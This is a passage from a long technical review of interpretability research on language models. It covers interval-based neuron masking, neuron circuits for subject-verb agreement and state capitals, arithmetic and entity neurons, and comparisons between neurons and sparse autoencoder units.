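which contains 98.8 per cent of the values if they follow a normal distribution.

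Haider and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of the hidden state that a layer produces, and they make their changes in the residual stream, so their neurons are not MLP neurons. The hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 coordinates, while each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons. The study therefore bears only indirectly on the hypothesis. It can show whether intervals are a useful way to read some set of axes, but not whether an MLP layer produces those axes.

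For example, the researchers examined science articles at different points of one coordinate's interval. Articles near the middle were about computer chips. Some near the upper end also involved business, such as one about Wi-Fi subscription plans, and some near the lower end involved world affairs or sport. One of the "sport" examples is about genetically altered laboratory mice that could run for hours, and it relates to sport only because the article calls them marathon racers. Gemini Pro, a Google language model, identified these themes, but it was given the possible labels and the part of the interval each article came from, so a blind test would be more convincing.

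### How far apart the curves have to be

Haider and colleagues report that the activation values for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that the curves for different concepts overlap little. An interval can identify a concept only if this overlap is very small.

Suppose the activations for concepts A and B are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The interval for A extends 2.5 on either side of A's mean. The table shows how often B's activations also fall in that interval, and how many of the tokens in it belong to A.

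| Distance between means | Share of B inside A's interval | Share of hits that are A, if A and B are equally common | Share of hits that are A, if A is 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 51% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 31% | 76% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 94% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 99% | 62% |

At a distance of 1, an activation inside the interval is almost no evidence of which concept is present. At a distance of 4, the two curves barely overlap, and the interval works well on a balanced dataset. But most concepts are rare in ordinary text. If A makes up 1 per cent of tokens, about seven out of eight hits are still B. Narrowing the interval to μ ± σ at the same distance raises A's share of hits to about 84 per cent, but the interval then misses a third of A's tokens.

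The measured overlaps are much larger than this would require. Haider and colleagues compared every pair of concepts within a dataset on each coordinate. For Llama and the six emotions, the overlap was more than 75 per cent in 42 per cent of these comparisons and less than 25 per cent in only 4 per cent. On AG-News the figures were 28 and 18 per cent. If overlap means the area that two curves share, even a 25 per cent overlap corresponds to a distance of only 2.3, at which A's interval covers 58 per cent of B. They acknowledge that the curves partly overlap and that their method cannot fully separate the concepts.

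The curves were further apart in BERT, where they overlapped by less than 25 per cent in 86 per cent of the comparisons on encyclopedia articles. However, the BERT and GPT-2 models had extra training on these classification tasks, which rewards a model for separating the labels. Llama had only a few examples in its prompt, so its results are better evidence of what ordinary training produces.

### Removing a concept by its intervals

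The main experiment tested whether intervals allow more precise changes to a model. For each concept, Haider and colleagues selected the top 30 per cent of coordinates in Llama, and the top half in GPT-2, by average size on texts with that label. They then compared two ways of removing the concept. Whole-neuron masking sets all of the selected coordinates to zero. Interval masking sets a selected coordinate to zero only if its value lies within the concept's interval. Ideally, the model would stop recognising that concept and still recognise the others.

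The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Removed concept, whole-neuron | Removed concept, interval | Other concepts, whole-neuron | Other concepts, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
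| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Interval masking removed the chosen concept as well as always setting the same coordinates to zero, and it did less damage to the other concepts and to Llama's predictions on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the AG-News intervals and to 12.8 when the same coordinates were always zero.

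The equal effect on the chosen concept is expected, because the interval contains nearly all of that concept's values, so the two methods do almost the same thing on those texts. On other texts, interval masking changes fewer values, so it should do less harm even if the intervals had no meaning. In Llama, it still cut accuracy on the other AG-News topics by almost half.

Two controls would help to separate these explanations, but Haider and colleagues report neither. The first uses random intervals that contain as many activations as the real ones, which would show how much of the advantage comes from changing fewer numbers. The second fits intervals along random directions in the stream. If these worked equally well, the advantage would not depend on the coordinates.

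One of their additional experiments suggests that the choice of coordinates may not matter much. They applied interval masking to units of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2 2B, and it again did less damage than switching the units off completely. With the larger dictionary, it reduced the drop on other concepts from 17.5 to 9.8 points and the rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 0.3. Haider and colleagues conclude that SAE units also mix concepts. But since the method helps in such different coordinates, it may help simply because it intervenes less often.

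The low perplexity has another possible cause. The intervals describe activations at the position where a model is about to predict a label, and most positions in a Wikipedia article are different. If activations at those positions often fall outside the intervals, then token position, rather than subject matter, explains why the method has little effect on ordinary text.

The results also depend on the layer. In GPT-2's tenth layer, for four of the six emotions, masking intervals lowered accuracy on the other emotions more than masking whole neurons did. For one of the four, accuracy on the other emotions fell by 41 points with intervals and 12 points with whole neurons, although masking intervals also removed the chosen emotion much better. Zeroing a coordinate on only some texts can evidently disturb a model more than always zeroing it.

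More favourable evidence comes from changing the interval's width. On AG-News, widening it from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the chosen topic from 90 to 61 per cent, while accuracy on other topics stayed above 93 per cent. Widening it further hardly changed accuracy on the chosen topic, but at 4.5 standard deviations accuracy on the others had fallen to 88 per cent. In Llama, the method also worked better on narrow grammatical concepts. Removing the question mark as a prediction lowered accuracy on it by 89 points. Accuracy on the other two punctuation marks fell by 9 points, compared with 23 under whole-neuron masking.

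None of these experiments isolates a single coordinate. Thirty per cent of Llama's stream is about 920 coordinates, and a concept can be easy to recognise from all of them together even if its curve overlaps heavily with those of other concepts on each one. If two concepts' means were only 0.2 standard deviations apart on every coordinate, and the noise was independent across coordinates, the best weighted sum of all 920 would separate the concepts by about 6 standard deviations. That weighted sum would be a direction in the stream, as the compression claim predicts, rather than a set of 920 meaningful intervals.

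Haider and colleagues also tried activation steering, which subtracts a single direction, the difference between the average vector for a topic and the average vector for the others. For sports, steering lowered Llama's accuracy on the topic by 98 points and on the others by 1, while interval masking lowered them by 98 and 34. Steering also did better on science and technology, but it failed to remove world news and usually raised perplexity more than masking did. For at least two of the four topics, then, a single direction across the whole stream was more selective than the intervals.

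### How later layers could use an interval

Even if each interval of a neuron's activation corresponded perfectly to one concept, later layers would still have to distinguish the intervals, because the neuron's writing direction is fixed. In the opening example, the neuron writes in the same direction for French text as for recipes, but four times as strongly. A later neuron that reads along that direction will respond to both unless it has a threshold between 1 and 4.

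A concept in a middle interval needs more than one threshold. If a is the first neuron's activation, a combination of three later ReLU neurons can detect values between 1 and 3:

ReLU(a − 1) − 2·ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

This is 0 below a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and falls back to 0 at a = 3, where it stays. The model can therefore use the interval, but it needs three later neurons to do so. Giving the concept its own neuron might work better.

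Interval codes have two other disadvantages. A neuron has only one activation per token, so it cannot be at both 1 for recipes and 4 for French when the text is a French recipe. Normalisation also rescales each token's vector by a different factor, so a boundary set at a fixed activation shifts from token to token for the later neurons that receive it.

These objections are weaker when the boundary is at zero, as it is for a gated neuron that represents one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. Later neurons can distinguish the two features by reading in opposite directions, and normalisation by length does not change the sign. The Llama neuron that Choi and colleagues described, with the eastern Sierra at one end and Portland at the other, may be an example of two intervals that the model can easily use.

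The final step of a model can also distinguish several intervals of an activation a without more neurons, because it compares the scores of different tokens. Suppose the score for "sports" is 0, the score for "business" is a − 1 and the score for "science" is 2a − 3, where the constants come from the rest of the stream. "Sports" then has the highest score when a is below 1, "business" when a is between 1 and 2, and "science" when a is above 2.

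For GPT-2, Haider and colleagues preferred to intervene after the last of the 12 layers, where this comparison is the only remaining way to tell intervals apart. Masking cannot show whether the model uses this comparison, because setting a coordinate to zero also removes evidence that simply grows with the activation. Performance on the chosen concept would therefore drop whether or not the model distinguished any intervals.

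### Bell curves are not a sign of meaning

Haider and colleagues treat the bell-shaped curves as part of the evidence for intervals. In Llama, the average kurtosis of a coordinate across texts with the same label was between 3.2 and 4.0, close to the value of 3 for a normal distribution. They also accepted a curve as normal if its cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal one, and nearly all coordinates passed on most datasets. This limit is lenient, since an equal mixture of two normal curves 3 standard deviations apart would pass despite having two separate peaks. It differs from a normal distribution by only about 6 points.

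More importantly, a direction with no special meaning would be expected to produce a normal curve. A reading along a random direction picks up a little of many features, and the sum of many small, independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution. A direction that carries one sparse feature should instead have values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few. If a feature has strength 1 on 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is about 98. With added noise from 100 other features in 4,096 dimensions, as in the earlier interference calculation, the kurtosis is still about 11.

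In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) use this departure from normality to search for interpretable directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) centres and rescales the data, then looks for the directions along which the data's distribution is least normal. According to *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), it was originally used to separate sources of sound in audio recordings. Liu and Han applied it to a million residual stream vectors per layer from each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The distribution was close to normal along random directions. It had heavier tails along the directions of published SAEs, although the SAEs were not trained for this, and the heaviest tails along the ICA directions.

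Experts then tried to label 50 ICA directions from each model and were highly confident in their labels for 127 of the 150. A second expert tested each of the 127 labels by writing sentences that should or should not activate the direction, and found full support for 121. One GPT-2 direction responds to the word "after". Its score was about −22 in two sentences containing the word, and between −1.0 and 1.5 when another word replaced it. The experts labelled only ICA directions, so the study does not show how many random directions would have received a confident label.

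A direction with a nearly normal curve may still be meaningful, however. Liu and Han found that directions with heavier tails tended to need less context, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 between kurtosis and the number of preceding tokens required. Heavy tails are typical of directions for single words and short phrases, so a direction for a broad property, such as an article's topic, could have a fairly ordinary curve. Haider and colleagues also measured each label separately, which removes some of the variation that would make a topic's direction look unusual. Their bell curves are therefore compatible with meaningful intervals, but they would probably have found similar curves along random directions.

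The ICA results give some support to treating the two signs of a direction separately. Liu and Han's experts labelled one sign at a time because opposite signs can correspond to different patterns. But most directions may not have two meanings. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* notes that in word embeddings, usually only one sign of an ICA direction is interpretable.

### Ranges of activation in image models

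Image models provide a more direct test, because researchers have applied intervals to actual neurons in these models, after a nonlinearity. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) mainly studies the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR or NOT, that best matched the parts of the images where the neuron's activation fell in that range.

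La Rosa and colleagues also tested untrained networks, a control that the language study lacked. Every range in those networks received a vague formula such as "black or blue or grey". In the trained network, 93 per cent of neurons had such a formula in their lowest range, 37 per cent had one in the next range up, and almost none had one in the upper three. Training therefore gives the higher ranges some specific content, but the lowest range usually carries no recognisable concept.

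Even in the highest range, the best formula covered only 22 per cent of the neuron's activations on average. Vague formulas scored better on the measure that the search maximised, which divides the area that both the neuron and the formula cover by the area that either covers. The average score was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, because colours and sky take up so much of most images. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a range has a meaning.

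The concepts in neighbouring ranges were related in some neurons and unrelated in others. One neuron responded to streets throughout its range, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, so one description could cover it. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, as the interval claim predicts. The researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range. An earlier study had put the share at 31 per cent for the highest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective.

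Some of the ranges may also be a by-product of the method. The algorithm returns five ranges whether or not the activations have natural gaps, and when La Rosa and colleagues asked for more ranges, they mostly got the same labels. Lower activations often came from the area around an object that activated the neuron strongly. A neuron that responds less at the edges of an object would produce this pattern, and its lower range would appear to represent the background. Preliminary experiments did suggest that the network's decisions depended on several ranges, which is more than anyone has shown for intervals in the MLP neurons of a language model.

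For those neurons, the closest evidence comes from the NeuronScope descriptions, which Liu and colleagues based only on strong activations. For one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions fell into several clearly separate groups. Each of these concepts can activate the neuron strongly, so a high activation is not enough to identify which one is present. The concepts might still occupy narrower bands within the high range, but Liu and colleagues did not compare how strongly each one activates the neuron.

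## Interventions: circuits built from neurons

Knowing what a neuron responds to, at any level of activation, doesn't tell us whether the model relies on it, so researchers change neurons while the model runs and record how its predictions change. In circuit tracing, they look for a small set of units that accounts for a given behaviour. Most recent circuit tracing uses SAE or transcoder units, but Arora and colleagues tested whether circuits of neurons could be just as small.

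### Scoring a circuit

A circuit consists of nodes, and a neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues set every node outside it to its average activation over a dataset and let the rest of the model run. Let m be a measure of performance on the task, M the full model, ∅ the model with all nodes set to their averages, and C̄ the model with only the circuit's nodes set to their averages. Then

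faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because it measures how well the model performs without the circuit. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0.5 with all nodes averaged. If the circuit alone reaches 3.65 and the model without it reaches 0.85, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

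If the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention layers run unchanged, so the scores measure only what the MLP layers contribute. Leaving a neuron out of the circuit also has little effect on the scores if its activation hardly varies, because its average activation is almost the same as its real one.

### Subject-verb agreement

The main task was to choose the right verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

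In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues compared circuits made from the coordinates of the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output m and the neuron activations h. They also used published SAEs for the first three, each eight times as wide as the residual stream.

They ranked the nodes by importance and kept the top ones. Their first ranking method, integrated gradients, moves each node's activation in ten steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other. At each step it measures the gradient, which is the rate at which the score difference changes with that activation. The node's importance is the average gradient times the total change in activation. For example, a neuron that goes from 0.5 on "The parent" to 2 on "The parents", with an average gradient of 0.4, would have an importance of 0.6.

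Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP output. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP output to represent neurons, which made neurons look much worse than SAE units. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

This result shows that the computation lines up better with the axes of h than with those of the MLP output, as one would expect if the nonlinearity privileges the neuron axes. It could hold even if neurons don't stand for concepts, because each neuron writes along a direction that can involve all 4,096 coordinates of the output, so one important neuron can make thousands of them important. Comparing the neurons with randomly rotated axes of h would have been a harder test.

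### Ranking neurons with RelP

Under integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE units. The second change was to rank nodes with RelP, which Jafari and colleagues (2025) developed at about the same time. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record its activations.
2. For the gradient calculation only, freeze the nonlinear parts at their current values. These are the factor used in normalisation, the attention weights, and the number between 0 and 1 by which SiLU multiplies its input.
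3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two readings, as in a gated neuron.
4. Calculate the gradient of the score difference for every neuron in one backward pass, and multiply it by the change in that neuron's activation between the two sentences.

The halving prevents double counting. In the earlier example, the gated neuron has a gate reading g = 3 and another reading u = −2. With SiLU's multiplier frozen at 0.953, the activation is 0.953·g·u, or about −5.7. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives −5.7 each for g and u, which add up to twice the activation. Without step 3, contributions would double every time a path went through an MLP layer.

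The researchers used the frozen model only to rank nodes, then tested the resulting circuits on the real model. With RelP, neuron circuits needed only about 200 nodes to be almost perfectly faithful and complete, about as many as circuits built from SAEs trained on the MLP output. RelP improved those SAE circuits only slightly and did not help the SAEs trained on the residual stream, so the weaker ranking method had hurt the results for neurons more. Neuron circuits also did well when the researchers ranked neurons without the second sentence of each pair.

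A six-token prompt has about 2.75 million neuron nodes, so a circuit of 200 leaves out nearly all of them. But the task depends on whether one noun is singular or plural, and 200 nodes across 32 layers average about six per layer. This looks more like a feature carried by small groups of neurons than by a single neuron, although the model also has to pass the information between tokens and choose a verb form.

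The connections were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. The string-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model had nine connections, though the task and search method were different.

### Why a small circuit can have polysemantic neurons

The size of a circuit depends on how many neurons matter for one task, while polysemanticity depends on what each neuron does across all kinds of text. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and recipes will look monosemantic in a dataset without recipes.

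A shared code can also produce small circuits. In the earlier example based on the construction of Hänni and colleagues, about 36 highly polysemantic neurons carry each pair of features. A behaviour that depended on six of these pairs would need at most about 216 neurons, roughly the size of the agreement circuit. Small circuits are therefore evidence against codes that spread every feature over much of a layer, but not against codes that use a few dozen polysemantic neurons for each feature.

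Some neurons in the agreement circuits seem to have several roles. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Its highest-ranked neuron, in layer 30, has strong positive activations on the English word "it" and strong negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English, while its positive activations seem to involve Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "to be able to". Another, in layer 17, is easier to describe. It has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages.

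In a clearer example, the researchers gave the chat version of the model 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons that mattered only when the sum ended in a particular digit. They found at least one for each digit. The importance of one neuron in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all others with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet its automatic description, from the project by Choi and colleagues, is about the word "and" before lists. The description may be poor, or the neuron may have different roles in arithmetic and ordinary prose.

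Arora and colleagues found no such patterns when they looked for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. The scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in a Claude model using a type of transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

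They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the summed scores of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. From these they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some names describe their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

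The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' names. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

The 23 neurons are only 9 per cent of the 257 in the circuit. The researchers chose them for their descriptions, so their tidy account is less surprising, and the other 234 might be much harder to interpret. The steering was also strong. A negative factor reverses what a neuron writes, which can change the answer even if the neuron had little effect on it before.

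Before choosing these neurons, Arora and colleagues excluded 12 others that were active on every dataset and at many token positions, reasoning that such neurons carry no useful information about a particular task. But seven of the 12 appear in the results of another experiment, in which the model inferred a user's gender, and each contributed between about 3 and 13.5 per cent on average. These neurons may resemble the dense component of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. A circuit that omits them can explain why the model answers "Austin" rather than another city, but it does not fully explain how the model produces the answer.

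The most convincing result concerns a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". One neuron therefore had a specific and fairly consistent effect, as the alignment claim predicts. The researchers did not test its effect in text about other subjects.

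### Grouping neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the selection previously done by hand. For each neuron in a circuit, they calculate how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. An algorithm groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models describe the groups. The researchers still choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the state capitals.

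On the earlier hand-made groups, the automatic descriptions of the inputs got about the same simulator scores as a human expert's (0.77 and 0.78). The automatic descriptions of the outputs scored higher than the expert's (0.81 and 0.65).

To test the new groups, the researchers set all the activations in one group to zero. This is a better test of whether the model relies on a group than multiplying its activations by −4. The table shows some of the results.

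| Correct answer | Group set to zero | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | none | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4–1.8% |
| Austin | "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Austin | "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| Sacramento | "capital city first token" | California 87.1%, CA 3.8% |
| Sacramento | "Los Angeles California" | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| Atlanta | "capital city first token" | Georgia 96.5%, GA 0.8% |
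| Atlanta | "Georgia Savannah" | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |

The group that promotes capitals had the expected effect in all three examples. The groups that link a city to its state were less consistent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group made Austin much less likely, but removing the "Los Angeles California" group barely changed the probability of Sacramento. In the Georgia example, the model gave "Georgia" a probability of about 63 per cent and "Atlanta" about 34 per cent when the researchers removed groups with little influence. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group made "Georgia" more likely, although the group's name suggests the opposite. Either information about the state also follows other paths through the model, or some groups have functions that their names don't describe.

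### Neurons that add

How many neurons a feature needs is easier to study in arithmetic, where the answer has a known structure. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the residual stream from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never output a month.

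The sum appears in the residual stream after layer 18's MLP. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When they kept only these neurons in that layer, accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 95 per cent normally. They chose the cut-off by eye, so 28 is not an exact count.

These neurons do not each stand for one sum. The model represents a sum n through several periodic features, each of which is a pair of numbers:

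cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

This pair works like the position of a hand on a clock face with T hours. The periods T include 2, 5 and 10. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same position on the ten-hour clock, so the model needs other periods to tell them apart. The 28 neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster writes the sum's position for one period.

One neuron cannot carry such a feature because the feature has two dimensions. If a neuron's activation followed the cosine with period 10, it would be the same for sums ending in 4 and in 6, and only the sine would distinguish them. The neurons are therefore interpretable in small groups, though no single neuron identifies the sum. The group is also not specific to one way of posing the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly describes an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models that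 each model uses for symbols, word problems and code.

### Neurons for one person or place

Facts about a well-known person might be a better fit for single neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons dedicated to one of 200 popular people and places. For each one, they wrote varied prompts containing the name and measured how far each neuron's activation, z, was from its usual value, in standard deviations. They then ranked the neurons by

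(average of z)² / (standard deviation of z across the prompts)

This score favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. If z averages 6, a neuron scores 36 when the spread is 1 and 12 when the spread is 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of the names. The top neuron for Barack Obama usually stayed the same when the researchers misspelled or rephrased his name.

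Yona and colleagues multiplied this neuron's activation by −3. A normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for such selective effects. The researchers conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall, but multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's contribution and triples its strength, which could also cancel information about Obama from other neurons. Setting the activation to zero would be a better test of necessity because it would only remove the neuron's own contribution.

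They also tried to restore knowledge when the name was missing. For a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they gave X an average vector for people and places, then activated the Obama neuron at that position. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the five most likely. Activating the right neuron recovered 63 per cent of the answers. Using the average vector alone recovered 1.8 per cent, and so did activating a neuron for someone or something else.

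These controls show that the neurons are not interchangeable. A single neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 people and places in this test, and using several added only one more. However, the researchers had already selected neurons that passed the first test, and they chose the activation strength separately for each name. The 41 successes are about a fifth of the original 200. The effects were also weaker in the other six models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

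The names were popular, so the results may not extend to obscure people. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features were the most likely to have their own neurons. The method also doesn't establish that these neurons are monosemantic, because it tests for a consistent response to one name but not for the neuron's activations across ordinary text.

### Features as groups of neurons

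The addition neurons suggest a position between one neuron per feature and features spread over a whole layer. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) developed a method based on this idea in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features*. They collect the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y

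Each column of Z describes a group of neurons, with a positive or negative weight for each member. Each column of Y gives the strengths of these groups on one token. The method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, requires only Y to be nonnegative, so neurons can have negative activations but groups can only be added, never subtracted. The researchers also keep the groups sparse, so each contains only a small share of the layer's neurons.

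An observer can interpret the groups even when some of their members have several roles, as in the earlier example with French text, recipes and legal citations.

Shafran and colleagues tested the groups by using them to steer text generation in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The groups steered the models towards the intended concepts better than SAE units did. They also did better than a direction calculated from labelled examples by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Related concepts often shared some of their neurons.

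Arora and colleagues regard this method as compatible with their own, since both start from neuron activations. But it loses some of the simplicity that makes single neurons attractive, because researchers have to choose the number of groups in advance and fit them to data. Successful steering shows only that activating a group has the intended effect on the text, and the model may not normally use those neurons as a unit.

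## Comparisons with learned dictionaries

Fitting groups of neurons to data is already a form of dictionary learning. SAEs and transcoders go further, because their units can point in any direction and outnumber the neurons. In 2023 two research groups reported that such units were much easier to interpret than neurons. Later comparisons were more favourable to neurons, and one found that many transcoder units are close copies of single neurons.

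### The 2023 case against neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on the neuron activations h, and analysed one with 4,096 units in detail.

One unit responded to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training text. Arabic script accounted for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the unit was active, and 98 per cent at high activations. Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model uses this direction.

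No neuron resembled the Arabic-script unit. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found Arabic script in only one example. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In the unit's direction, 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1, and an SAE trained on a second copy of the model, with different random starting weights, had a very similar unit. The feature is therefore real but spread over neurons, as the rival view predicts. But they chose this feature because it was easy to test, and features are more likely to share neurons in a layer with 512 neurons than in one with 14,336.

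Cunningham and colleagues, who had developed the approach independently, also reported highly interpretable units in language models that year.

Bricken and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. A single neuron can only be on or off. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, is then:

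- ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 if the neuron responds only to A, because the model has to guess among three tokens in the other cases
- ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it responds to A and B, because the model always has to guess between two

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The same is true with two neurons. If one responds to A and B and the other to A and C, together they identify all four features and the loss can fall to zero. If one responded only to A and the other only to B, the loss would be about 0.35. With three neurons, though, A, B and C can each have their own, and D is identified when all three are off. The argument is strongest when neurons are scarce, as in the theory of shared codes.

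### Better conditions for neurons

Automatic scores seemed to confirm the advantage of dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider such scores the main reason researchers turned to them. They cite two 2025 studies by Paulo and colleagues, in which SAE units scored higher than neurons and transcoder units scored higher still.

A dictionary unit is inactive on most tokens by design, while a gated neuron almost always has some small activation. Neurons may therefore score badly because of activations that hardly matter. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping only the ten largest neuron activations on each token. They compared these with the full activations, with SAEs trained on the MLP output, and with MLP layers whose weights were random. The table shows four of their measures for a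 middle layer of each model:

- **Description.** A language model describes a unit, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate it.
- **Probing.** A classifier tries to detect a concept from a few units.
- **Disentangling.** Removing a few units should stop a classifier from confusing two concepts, such as gender and profession.
- **Splitting.** This is how far a simple concept, such as words starting with S, is divided among several units. Lower is better.

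| Measure and model | SAE | All neuron activations | Ten largest | Random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, Gemma 2 2B | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Description, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Probing, Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Probing, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Disentangling, Gemma 2 2B | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
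| Disentangling, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Splitting, Gemma 2 2B | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Splitting, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Keeping only the ten largest activations closes most of the gap in description scores. But it also makes probing perform worse than it does on a random layer, so the weaker activations carry information about the concepts even though they are harder to describe.

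Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a limited advantage. In these two layers the SAEs are slightly better at probing, although the paper describes neurons as comparable or slightly better. It also treats the neurons' low splitting scores as evidence in their favour. Random layers score almost as low, so a low score does not show that neurons match concepts.

### How reliable the measures are

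In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited several of these measures by running each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the measure's random choices, such as which units it samples. He used the spread of the results to calculate how far two single scores must differ before the difference is likely to be real.

For description scores, the threshold was 0.016. The difference of 0.010 between SAEs and the ten largest neuron activations is below this threshold, while the difference of about 0.07 for all activations is well above it. For probing, the threshold was 0.012 with five units and 0.035 with one. The difference of 0.019 in Gemma falls between these two values, so it may or may not be meaningful. These thresholds are rough guides, since Chanin tested SAEs on the residual stream and not neurons.

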